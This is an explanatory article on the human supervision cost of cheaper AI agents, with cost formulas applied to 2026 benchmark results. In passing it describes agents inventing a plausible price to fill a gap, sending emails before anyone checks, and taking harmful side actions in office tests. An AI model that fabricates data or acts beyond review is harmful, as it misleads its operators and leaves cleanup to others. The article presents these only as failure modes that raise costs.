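# The hidden cost of supervising cheaper, less reliable AI agents

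## What work does an AI agent leave to people, and why might a cheaper one leave more?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps with limited human direction, using tools such as web search, a spreadsheet or an email account. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and prepare documents, and usually pay for them by the amount of computing they use. They also pay the people who tell the agent what to do, check its work and fix its mistakes. Those people are already on the payroll, so their hours do not appear on the AI bill. Switching to a cheaper agent should reduce that bill, but if the agent also fails more often, staff may spend more time on its work, which would offset some of the saving.

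Suppose a purchasing manager at a food company needs a report on four firms that could supply cardboard packaging. The manager asks an AI agent to collect each firm's prices, delivery times and safety certificates and to recommend one firm.

Before the agent starts, the manager has to write down what the report needs, including the order volume, the currency, which certificates count and which internal files the agent may open. If the manager leaves out that the factory needs delivery within ten days, the agent may well recommend a firm that takes thirty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You just hired a million bad employees*, reports an estimate by George Sivulka, whose company Hebbia sells AI tools to businesses, that only one employee in a hundred knows how to give an AI system the context it needs. This is a guess, and one that suits his business, but the difficulty will be familiar to anyone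 who has briefed a new colleague.

Then the manager waits. Waiting wastes time only if the manager can't do other work meanwhile, so it usually matters less than the steps before and after it.

When the report arrives, the manager has to check it, which means reading or testing it to find out whether it is good enough to use. *Checking* can take two minutes of skimming or an afternoon of opening every price list and redoing the sums. Suppose a careful check shows that the agent compared one firm's price per hundred boxes with another's price per thousand. The manager then has to make a *correction*, which means repairing or redoing a faulty output before anyone uses it. The manager can do this by hand or have the agent try again, which uses more computing and produces a new version to check.

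Suppose the manager also misses that one firm's safety certificate, which the report lists as valid, expired in the spring. This is an *escaped error*, one that passes checking and reaches a *recipient*, the colleague, customer or other person who receives the output and may have to repair it. Here the recipient is the finance department, which places the order. Weeks later, somebody has to cancel it, find another supplier and explain the gap in supply to the factory. This is *cleanup*, the work of undoing an error's effects after someone has used the output or the agent has acted. Agents can act without waiting for anyone, so cleanup is sometimes needed before checking starts. An agent with access to the manager's email might ask all four firms to quote for the wrong volume before the manager has read the report.

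*Supervision work* is the instructing, checking, correcting and cleaning up that an agent leaves to people. The manager is the *operator*, the person who uses the agent and whom the company expects to check its output.

### Three payers

The AI budget covers the *inference price*, the charge for the computing that runs the model on a task. Sellers usually set this price per *token*, a short piece of text used as the unit for metering and billing. The operator's time comes out of a department's wage budget. The recipient's time comes out of another department's wage budget or, if the recipient is a customer, out of no company budget.

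The AI invoice shows only the price of inference. The manager's salary is the same whether the supplier report took twenty minutes or two hours, so the extra time doesn't show up there either. But the company loses whatever else the manager would have done with that time.

Work can also shift to other people or become a software expense. An operator who skips the check passes the errors on to the recipient. Vague instructions can raise the token bill when agents run repeatedly to correct themselves, which Sivulka calls "looping". Wallstreetcn's *UBS Corporate Survey* (2026), an account of research that the bank UBS published in August, describes firms paying for an automated code reviewer, CodeRabbit, because AI now produces code far faster than their staff can review it. Such firms may spend more on software but have less supervision work.

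### Hidden cost and added cost

People easily confuse two claims about supervision work. The first is that it is hidden, because its cost falls in a budget that nobody compares with the AI bill. The second is that choosing a cheaper agent increases the work.

The AI bill leaves out the time people spend supervising an agent, but a cheaper agent doesn't necessarily add to that time. If the manager spends forty minutes on each supplier report with either agent, switching to the cheaper one saves the company the full drop in the bill. The drop overstates the saving only if the manager's time increases, say to fifty-five minutes.

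The two claims also need different evidence. A time log can show how much supervision work there is, and an experiment that compares people working with and without AI can show whether AI saves time once that work is included. Showing that a cheaper agent causes more supervision work requires giving the same tasks to a cheap agent and an expensive one and timing the people who deal with the results, and such studies are much rarer.

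### Why more failures should mean more work

An agent's *failure rate* is the share of tasks on which its output is not good enough to use. In an invented example, the manager orders a hundred supplier reports over a year. The expensive agent would fail on five of them and the cheap one on fifteen. The manager reads every report and catches four out of five failures.

With the expensive agent, the manager corrects four bad reports and misses one. With the cheap agent, the manager corrects twelve and misses three, so correction and cleanup both triple. But the manager reads a hundred reports in either case, and if reading takes most of the time, total supervision work may grow only a little. The cheap agent's extra failures therefore matter most where a single repair is expensive, such as when the company has already signed a contract.

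Checking time can vary with the agent's reliability, though. A manager has to check a corrected report again. A manager who has found several errors may start opening every source, while one whose agent is nearly always right may only spot-check, in which case the more expensive agent also saves checking time. A cheaper agent might also need longer instructions to do the same job.

The kind of failure matters as much as the number. If an agent stops halfway and reports that it could not open a price list, the manager knows at once and loses a few minutes. If it fills the gap with a plausible price instead, the company may lose a contract. A cheap agent whose failures are obvious could therefore leave less work than an expensive agent that fails less often but in ways that are harder to spot.

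### The 2026 turn to cheaper models

In the spring of 2026, technology executives were still urging staff to use as much AI as they could, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, an Associated Press report of 28 July. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told O'Brien that token costs at the big businesses the firm advises had been doubling almost every other month. Wang gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers spending $200 per developer per month, or $4 million a month. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report of 18 June, says costs rose because agents use more computing than chatbots do and because the AI companies had moved from flat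 subscriptions to charging by the token.

Some firms responded by using less AI. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reported on 28 May that Microsoft had cancelled most of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, partly over cost. Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026) reported that Uber had capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee. Amazon and Meta dropped the leaderboards that ranked staff by AI use. A cap alone need not affect the failure rate, since staff can use the same agent for fewer tasks, but switching to another model might.

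Caixin's *瑞银：60%的企业正通过设立“护栏”机制控制AI支出* (2026) covers a UBS report, released on 23 June by the analyst Karl Keirstead's team, which found that 60% of companies were introducing some kind of guardrail to monitor or limit token use. That figure circulated together with news of firms moving to cheaper Chinese models, but the move was a separate trend with no percentage attached, so the figure doesn't show how many firms switched. 赵, in *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出，企业转向低成本模型与开源中国模型*, gives a longer account of the same report, including a company that cut its internal AI tools from five to two and a large global bank that had begun running Qwen, a model from Alibaba, on its own machines to balance its use of Claude.

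*Corporate America Has Suddenly Decided to Stop Blowing Money on AI* (Au-Yeung, Bindley and Li, 2026), the best-known report of the shift, appeared in The Wall Street Journal on 24 July. It found that companies big and small were starting to use lower-priced models, some of them Chinese, in many cases alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Some used the most advanced model to plan a task and a cheaper one to carry it out. Companies also saved money by limiting new hires' access to the top models. This is a little worrying for supervision, because new hires are probably also the people least able to spot a wrong price in a supplier report.

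Many of the cheaper models are *open-weight*, meaning that users can download them and run them on their own systems. On 18 July Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of AI systems. The Next Web reported that Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens US firms used there in one July week, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had halved its AI spending by pushing staff towards two Chinese model families, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the startup Lindy had moved all of its traffic from Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

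The shift looks larger in tokens than in spending. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. OpenRouter is also a poor guide to large companies. UBS's August survey covered mostly large businesses outside the technology industry. Respondents still usually chose GPT and Claude, and the new attention to cost had "not yet translated into a pullback in AI spending".

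Even so, the pressure to economise lasted into the autumn. In October, Kelly (2026) reported in *AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans that year because of token costs. The figure comes from Cloudera, a software vendor, which is a reason for some caution. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* that bills were still rising while the price of a token fell.

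At some of the companies in UBS's August survey, employees who reach a usage quota move automatically to a slower, lower-tier model. They may then check the weaker model's work the same way they checked the stronger one's.

### Cheaper does not have to mean less reliable

Cheaper agents are often less reliable, particularly when a buyer moves down one company's range or back to an older model, as some firms in the Financial Times report encouraged staff to do. But a price can also be low for reasons unrelated to quality. The same report attributed the lower prices of Chinese AI companies to more efficient models and cheaper energy, and O'Brien describes Kimi and GLM as nearly matching the top US models at a fraction of the price.

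Several buyers say they lost nothing by using cheaper models. DoorDash's chief technology officer told reporters that Kimi gave better quality at lower cost on what the company calls lower-level work. The legal AI company Harvey mixed GLM with Claude Opus and cut its inference costs by a factor of three without lowering quality, according to Digital Today. If that is right, Harvey's operators had no extra failures to correct after the switch. However, these companies are describing their own purchasing decisions, and they report quality and AI spending but not staff hours before and after. In July, Fortune (2026) still listed the performance of cheaper models in higher-stakes uses as an open question.

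One of the few head-to-head comparisons from that summer has the same gap. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built a web browser twice. *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (锦缎, 2026), a Chinese retelling of the Journal's report, puts the cost at a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 with Cursor's own Composer model working alongside Claude Opus 4.8. There is no figure for how long Cursor's engineers spent on either browser.

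For an ordinary office task the sums are far smaller, and a few minutes of somebody's time can cancel the saving. 赵 quotes June prices of $5 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and $50 for its Fable 5. If the supplier report takes 100,000 output tokens, the cheaper model saves $4.50 on output. At a wage cost of $60 an hour, that pays for four and a half minutes of the manager's time.

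## How do you price an agent once people's time is counted?

To compare two agents fairly, a buyer has to add the cost of supervision work to the inference price. Every output needs checking, but only the failures need correction, so the average cost of correction per task is the failure rate multiplied by the cost of one correction:

cost per task = inference price + checking cost + (failure rate × correction cost)

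In the supplier report example, suppose the manager's time costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute. At the June prices, the report costs about $5 on the expensive model and 50 cents on the cheap one. Suppose also that the manager needs 40 minutes to read a report and an hour to correct a bad one. With the same failure rates as before, 5% and 15%, a report costs $5 + $40 + (0.05 × $60), or $48, from the expensive agent and $0.50 + $40 + (0.15 × $60), or $49.50, from the cheap one. Switching to the cheap agent cuts the AI bill by 90% but raises the total cost by $1.50 per report.

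If the manager catches every failure and every correction works, each task ends in one usable report. The cost per task then equals the *full cost per accepted result*, which is the total cost of inference and supervision divided by the number of usable results.

Real checks miss things, so a fuller sum needs a cost for escaped errors, and another for the time spent writing instructions if one agent needs longer ones. Suppose the manager catches four failures in five, and cleaning up after a missed one takes five hours. An average failure then costs 0.8 × 60 minutes of correction plus 0.2 × 300 minutes of cleanup, or 108 minutes. The expensive agent's reports now cost $50.40 each and the cheap agent's $56.70. Cleanup has widened the gap from $1.50 to $6.30, although four failures in five never leave the manager's desk. (This assumes that the cleanup ends with a usable report. If nobody replaces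 the bad ones, the company also has to divide by fewer results.)

### The break-even failure cost

If checking takes the same time with both agents, it drops out of the comparison. The buyer only has to weigh the lower price against the extra failures. Over a hundred reports, the cheap agent saves $450 of inference and produces ten more failures, so the company has $45 to spend on each extra failure before the saving is gone. This is the *break-even failure cost*, the human cost of one failure above which the more expensive, more reliable agent is cheaper overall:

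break-even failure cost = difference in inference price ÷ difference in failure rate

Here that is $4.50 ÷ 0.10 = $45, or 45 minutes of the manager's time. If the manager can fix a bad report in ten minutes, the cheap agent saves the company $3.50 per report. If a fix takes an hour, the expensive agent costs less overall.

The number of minutes depends on what the person's time costs. The same $45 covers an hour and a half of repairs by a clerk who costs $30 an hour, but only about 22 minutes by a lawyer who costs $120 an hour. So one company could sensibly give the cheap agent to its clerks and the expensive one to its lawyers, even if the cheap agent fails equally often for both.

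The saving from a cheaper agent is the price difference minus the cost of any extra time spent checking its work. If the manager spends one more minute reading each of the cheap agent's reports, the saving per report falls to $3.50 and the break-even failure cost falls to $35.

The price in this sum is the price of a whole attempt, which depends on how many tokens the agent uses as well as the price per token. In *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it used a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so the two cost about the same per task.

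*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a similar ratio to compare working with and without AI. It divides the time a tool saves per task by the extra errors it lets through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to decide whether a treatment is worth its price. Lijo leaves readers to estimate the time an error takes, which seems right, since a wrong figure in a board memo is a very different mistake from a wrong colour on a slide.

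### Cost-of-pass

A better-known measure already accounts for failure. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the expected price of one correct answer as the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. An agent that charges 10 cents an attempt and succeeds one time in five needs five attempts on average, so a correct answer costs 50 cents. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it every time. If it never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

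This improves on comparing token prices. Erol and colleagues ran models on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and assumed that a human expert could take over wherever that was cheaper. The expected cost per problem was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, whose tokens are very cheap, and $2.03 with o3-mini, which costs more per token but solves more of the problems.

However, the measure leaves out human checking. To estimate the price of an attempt, Erol and colleagues multiply the tokens used by their price and add any charges for outside tools. They don't need to pay a person to recognise a correct answer, because a mathematics problem in a benchmark comes with an answer key. A supplier report has no answer key, so somebody has to read every attempt, including the bad ones. With that reading included, the formula becomes:

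cost per success = (inference price + checking cost) ÷ success rate

Counting people's time matters because checking usually costs far more than inference. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) calculates the cost-of-pass of three models for an agent that resolves support tickets. The prices are list prices from July 2026, but the success rates and token counts are illustrative. The last column below adds two minutes of checking per attempt at $60 an hour, which is not part of Costa's example.

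| Model | Price per attempt | Success rate | Cost-of-pass | With two minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.24 | 75% | $0.32 | $2.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.13 | 45% | $0.29 | $4.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.04 | 12% | $0.37 | $17.03 |

Costa points out that Flash-Lite, the cheapest model per attempt, is the most expensive per success. Luna has the lowest cost per success, by about three cents. But Luna needs more attempts than Sonnet, and somebody has to check each one. Once a check costs more than three cents, or about two seconds of somebody's time, Sonnet is cheaper.

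Checking also weakens the case for trying a cheap model first and passing its failures to a better one. Costa puts the cost of using Luna first and Sonnet second at 31 cents per success, slightly less than Sonnet alone. When a person spends two minutes checking each attempt, the cost rises to $3.90, against $2.99 for Sonnet alone. Trying the cheap model first can still make sense where software can do the checking, for example by running a program's tests.

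Costa also quotes a comparison that the OPPO AI Agent Team ran on GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 61.8% correctly at a cost-of-pass of $3.54, and GPT-4.1 answered 53.3% correctly at $0.98. If a person has to check each answer, GPT-4.1 stays cheaper per correct answer until a check costs about $10, or ten minutes at $60 an hour. If each check takes fifteen minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is cheaper, despite its higher cost-of-pass.

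### What OpenAI's own figures give

The most detailed public numbers for this calculation come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors that each account for over 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI deliverables with the human one without being told which was which, though they could sometimes recognize a model by its style.

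An appendix prices these 220 tasks. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do one unaided, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $361 using median wages for each occupation. Reviewing an AI deliverable took 109 minutes, or $86. They then calculate what would happen if an expert tried the model once, reviewed the draft, and redid the whole task whenever the draft was not better than the human version. This is the formula from the start of the section, with a complete redo as the correction cost. No expert worked this way, so the results are calculated from separate measurements.

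The table gives the published win rates and savings for four OpenAI models. A saving of 1.18× means that work costing $361 unaided costs about $306 with the model, and a figure below 1 means that using the model costs more than working unaided. The price per draft and the total in dollars are reconstructed from the published averages and ratios.

| Model | Win rate | Price per draft (derived) | Naive saving | Saving, one try then redo | Total, one try then redo (derived) |
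|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | 5,172× | 0.90× | $402 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | 1,265× | 1.06× | $342 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | 480× | 1.13× | $321 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | 474× | 1.18× | $307 |

The naive saving divides the expert's cost by the model's, without counting quality, review or rework. GPT-4o is by far the best on that measure, at less than a tenth of GPT-5's cost. Once the expert's time is counted, the order reverses and GPT-4o is the worst of the four, costing about $41 more per task than having the expert do the work alone. It is also slower, with a speed ratio of 0.87×.

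The published savings compare AI with no AI, but all four models did the same tasks, so the same table can also be used to compare cheap and expensive models. A buyer who chose o4-mini over GPT-5 would save about 50 cents of inference per task but get ten more failed drafts per hundred, which adds about $36 of expected rework per task, or 40 minutes of an expert's time. Choosing o4-mini would save money only if redoing a failed task cost less than about $4.80, which buys a little over five minutes of an expert's time at the wage these figures imply, and redoing a task takes nearly seven hours.

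A draft is worth reviewing only if the chance of accepting it, multiplied by the $361 it would save, exceeds the $86 cost of the review. The win rate therefore has to be above about 24%, and GPT-4o's is half that. Cutting GPT-4o's price wouldn't make its drafts worth reviewing, because they already cost only seven cents each.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the cost of having an expert request new drafts until one is good enough. They add the cost of a draft to the cost of a review and divide by the win rate, which gives cost-of-pass with human review included. If a win counts as a success, inference alone costs 56 cents per success for GPT-4o and $1.95 for GPT-5. With review, the costs are about $689 and $222. Patwardhan and colleagues say this method overstates the cost of using the models, because a real user would improve the prompt between tries and get faster at reviewing.

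### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that people redo a failed draft from scratch. Someone who receives a good spreadsheet with one wrong column will usually just fix the column, so the table below shows the total if correcting a failed draft costs less than starting again.

| Cost of correcting one failed draft | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full redo ($361) | $402 | $342 | $307 |
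| Half a redo | $244 | $214 | $197 |
| A tenth of a redo | $118 | $112 | $109 |
| Nothing | $86.07 | $86.29 | $86.76 |

If a repair costs a tenth of a redo, all three models cut the cost of the work by about two thirds, and GPT-4o goes from losing money to saving it. GPT-5 is still the cheapest overall, but its lead over o4-mini shrinks from $35 to $3. The models with lower prices become cheaper overall only when a repair costs almost nothing. Cheaper repairs therefore affect whether to use AI much more than which model to buy, though a $3 lead is small enough for other errors in the calculation to reverse it.

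Lijo also estimates that GPT-5 makes the expert 1.12 times faster if repairing a flawed draft takes as long as redoing the task, and 3.56 times faster if repairs take no time. Even a perfect model wouldn't raise that above 3.56, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each draft. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, as Lijo quotes it, described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but that figure covers only the model's part of the work.

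There is some evidence that many repairs would be quick. GPT-5 lost to the human expert mainly because of formatting errors, such as black squares in its PDFs. A prompt telling it to check its formatting eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five points, worth about $18 a task if failures mean a full redo. Claude, Gemini and Grok more often lost because they failed to follow the instructions, which could take longer to fix. There is no such breakdown for o4-mini, so the cost of repairing its drafts is a guess.

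Applying the same 109-minute review time to every model is also doubtful. That figure is the average time graders spent the first time they graded a task, and they were ranking two or more deliverables against each other. An operator reads only one draft and probably knows the job better, but has no human version to compare it with. Review time probably also varies by model. A reviewer can quickly reject a draft with an obvious defect, and promised files were often missing from Gemini's and Grok's work. A draft with one wrong number in a correct-looking table may take the full 109 minutes.

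Small differences in review time matter more than the whole difference in inference price. If o4-mini's drafts took 40 seconds longer to review than GPT-5's, the extra time would cancel the 50 cents saved on inference. GPT-5's drafts could instead take longer to review, perhaps because they are longer. If a repair costs a tenth as much as a full redo, four extra minutes of review per draft would erase GPT-5's advantage. If the work has to be fully redone, the extra review time would have to reach about 45 minutes.

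Patwardhan and colleagues also assume that the reviewer catches every bad draft, and they acknowledge that their calculations exclude catastrophic mistakes. Suppose reviewers miss one failure in ten. About seven bad drafts in a hundred would get past review with o4-mini and six with GPT-5. If cleaning up after each one costs $5,000, the one extra missed failure per hundred tasks adds about $50 a task to the cost of choosing o4-mini, more than the cost of all the extra rework. GDPval has no data on whether reviewers miss the same share of each model's failures.

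The definition of failure has the opposite effect, because the calculation counts a draft as failed whenever the grader did not prefer it to an experienced professional's work, including when the two tied. Many such drafts would be usable. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% rated catastrophic. The most common verdict was that the draft was acceptable but weaker than the human one, and in 23% of ratings the second expert thought the AI's version was better.

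If only the bad and catastrophic drafts need redoing, GPT-5's failure rate falls from 61% to about 18%, and its total cost falls from $307 to about $151. Nobody regraded o4-mini's losing drafts. If the same share of them were bad or catastrophic as of GPT-5's, the difference in failure rates would shrink to about three points, and the break-even failure cost would rise to about $17, or 19 minutes of a person's time. GPT-5 would still be about $10 a task cheaper if people redid the failed drafts in full. If they could repair each one for a tenth of the cost of redoing it, the two models' totals would be within a dollar of each other.

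The calculation leaves out costs on both sides. It ignores that human work also needs review and is sometimes bad, which makes AI look worse than it should. But it also leaves out the time needed to instruct the model, because the experts wrote detailed requests in advance. In a separate test with prompts less than half as long, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. An operator would have to spend time supplying that context or accept more failures.

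The tasks are also unusually large for everyday office use. A few very long ones pull up the average, though half of the 220 take five hours or less. A buyer with twenty-minute tasks can't assume that review would still take about a quarter of the time, or that a failure would cost hundreds of dollars.

### The same sum with 2026 models

All four models in that table have since been superseded. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores count ties as successes, which the 2025 cost calculation did not, so part of the jump from GPT-5's 39% comes from the change of measure. The newer measure is probably better for a buyer, since a draft as good as an expert's is good enough to use.

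If review still costs $86 and a redo $361, the expected cost of rework with GPT-5.5 falls to about $55, for a total of about $141 plus inference. That would be roughly 2.6 times cheaper than an unaided expert, compared with 1.18 times for GPT-5 in 2025. Review would make up about 60% of the human cost, up from 28% of the total cost with GPT-5. Further model improvements could save at most the remaining $55 in rework, so the next large saving would have to come from faster or less frequent review.

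Better models also make it harder to generalise about cheap and expensive ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro fails on 17.6 more tasks per hundred than GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 is worth about $64 more per task if a person redoes each failed task in full, and about $6 more if repairs cost a tenth as much as redos. No plausible saving on tokens would cover $64, but one might cover $6. The failure rates of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ by less than two percentage points, so the better model is worth at most $7 more per task with full redos and about 70 cents more with the cheaper repairs. When two agents are this close, an extra dollar of inference per task is worth paying only if a failure costs more than about $53.

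A more expensive model is sometimes no more reliable. GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5 but scored slightly lower on GDPval, at 82.3%. However expensive failures are, Pro isn't worth buying for this kind of work unless its drafts are quicker to check. But on a test of web research, Pro scored 90.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%, so Pro might be worth its price for other kinds of tasks.

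Since then, the published scores have become less useful for this calculation. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced three models called Sol, Terra and Luna in July, used GDPval-AA v2 instead. In this version of the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis runs on the same 220 tasks, AI judges compare the models' deliverables in pairs, and the results become *Elo* ratings, as in chess. Sol scored 1,748, Terra 1,593 and Luna 1,592, at launch prices of $30, $15 and $6 per million output tokens. By the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer Sol's work to Luna's about 71% of the time and would have almost no preference between Terra's and Luna's, although Terra's tokens cost two and a half times as much.

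However, preferences don't measure how often a model fails. Sol could win 71% of its contests with Luna even if both models produced usable work every time. The break-even failure cost would then be infinite, and the buyer should take Luna. If Luna's work was useless in the contests it lost, the break-even cost might be a few dollars.

Using the human experts as a yardstick doesn't solve this problem, because estimates of the failure rate still disagree. The benchmark's scale puts expert work at about 1,000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's reference page, *GDPval-AA v2*. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,494 would mean that it beats the expert on about 94% of tasks, for a failure rate near 6%. OpenAI's own wins-or-ties score gives a failure rate of 15%. If people redo every failed task in full, the two estimates differ by about $35 a task, as much as the entire difference between o4-mini and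 GPT-5 a year earlier.

Even that rough conversion is not possible with the current version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, because its scale is tied to a DeepSeek model instead of to human work. In its November ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1,866 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 1,856, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. OpenAI's economists still use the benchmark, however. In December, the company's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) linked larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in business use of its most capable models.

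## How much less reliable are cheaper agents?

GDPval no longer provides a usable failure rate for the break-even calculation, but several other tests from 2026 compare cheap and expensive models and report both price and failure rate for each. They don't measure how long people would take to deal with the failures.

### Office tasks

In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) ran 24 models on 690 tasks in a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, customer records, a project board and website statistics. In one task, the agent must find out whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a meeting. A program then compares the final state of the office with the correct one. Some failures only leave a task undone, but in others the agent does something wrong, such as emailing the wrong person. Styles and Miller call these wrong actions harmful side effects. They are a reasonable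 proxy for cleanup work, because an email like that goes out before anyone can check it.

| Model | Cost per task | Completed | Harmful side effect | Failed without harm (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | $0.003 | 70.7% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.022 | 88.0% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.076 | 95.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $0.355 | 97.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |

Qwen3.5 costs less than a hundredth as much as Fable 5, but it fails about 13 times as often and does something harmful about 11 times as often.

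Better models fail much less often on these tasks, but when they do fail, somebody probably still has to repair the damage. In Styles and Miller's own figures, Fable 5 failed on about 16 tasks and did something harmful on about 13 of them, although they write that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Its share of harmful failures is larger than Qwen3.5's, but 16 failures are too few to show a real difference.

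Fable 5 costs 35 cents more per task than Qwen3.5 but fails on 27 fewer tasks per hundred, so it is cheaper overall if each failure costs more than $1.30 ($0.352 ÷ 0.27). That is 78 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour. Noticing that an email went to the wrong customer and writing an apology takes longer, so Fable 5 would usually be cheaper overall. Qwen3.5 would also lose its price advantage if each task took 21 seconds longer to check than Fable 5's.

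Gemini 3.1 Pro costs 7 cents more per task than Qwen3.5 and is the better buy if a failure takes more than about 18 seconds to deal with. Fable 5, the most expensive model, costs another 28 cents per task and prevents only 2.2 more failures per hundred tasks than Gemini. It is therefore the better buy only if a failure takes more than about 13 minutes, or $13, to deal with. This threshold is rough because the difference between the two models is only 15 of 690 tasks.

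The WorkBench prices are probably too high, because Styles and Miller charged every token at the full rate. Sellers discount text that an agent sends again at each step, such as its instructions. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, Xu and Wu (2026) found that this discount applied to 95% of the text their agents read and cut the cost of a task with GPT-5.5 from 21 cents to 4. If the WorkBench prices fell by the same proportion, Fable 5 would be cheaper overall than Qwen3.5 once a failure took about 15 seconds to deal with, and cheaper than Gemini once it took about two and a half minutes.

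The failure rates are probably lower than they would be in real use. The simulated inbox holds 500 emails, while a real one holds thousands of old messages and spam. The tasks and answers have also been public since 2024, so some models may have been trained on them. It's hard to say whether that would lower the failure rates of the cheap models or the expensive ones more.

Xu and Wu also compared two models from the same company, which is relevant to buyers who save money by choosing a supplier's cheaper model. On 40 tasks from eight fields, with the same written guidance, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 42.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeded 64.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 cost 6.5 times as much, but the difference was only 3.4 cents a task. The more expensive model saves money overall if a failure costs more than 16 cents, which is roughly the cost of ten seconds of somebody's time.

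### Cheap models that are nearly as reliable

Price is a poor guide to reliability when comparing models from different companies. In WorkBench, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's budget model, cost more per task than DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-4.6 but completed fewer tasks than any of them. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, cost 31 cents per task, nearly as much as Fable 5, but completed only 61% of tasks.

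Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, found similar mismatches with a stricter measure. They gave each model three attempts at every task and counted only the tasks it passed all three times, which seems reasonable for a job that recurs every week. The table below covers 161 tasks, such as sorting email and coordinating several office systems.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Passed all three | Passed at least once |
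|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 70.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.47 | 68.3% | 81.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | $0.54 | 60.2% | 75.8% |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 57.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.51 | 55.9% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 48.4% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.07 | 42.2% | 71.4% |

GLM 5 Turbo reached 95% of GPT 5.4's score for a fifth of the price. On WorkBench, GLM-4.6 finished 1.2 points behind GPT-5.4, also at a fifth of the price. When Ye and colleagues tested later models, GLM 5.2 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, passing 65.8% of the tasks all three times compared with 62.9%.

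Neither column of scores gives the failure rate for a single attempt, which lies somewhere between them. If GPT 5.4 and GLM 5 Turbo differ by two or three points on a single attempt, as both columns suggest, GPT becomes the better choice once a failure costs somewhere between $14 and $22. For a company whose failures take five minutes to fix, GLM is the better choice of the two. The same company might still pay for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is cheaper and more reliable than GPT 5.4 and beats GLM once a failure costs somewhere between $3 and $5.

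Ye and colleagues also calculate the cost of getting a task right three times out of three. Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest cost, at 31 cents, compared with $2.06 for Sonnet. Like cost-of-pass, this measure leaves out human checking. If a person spends one minute checking each attempt, the cost rises to about $6.50 for either model.

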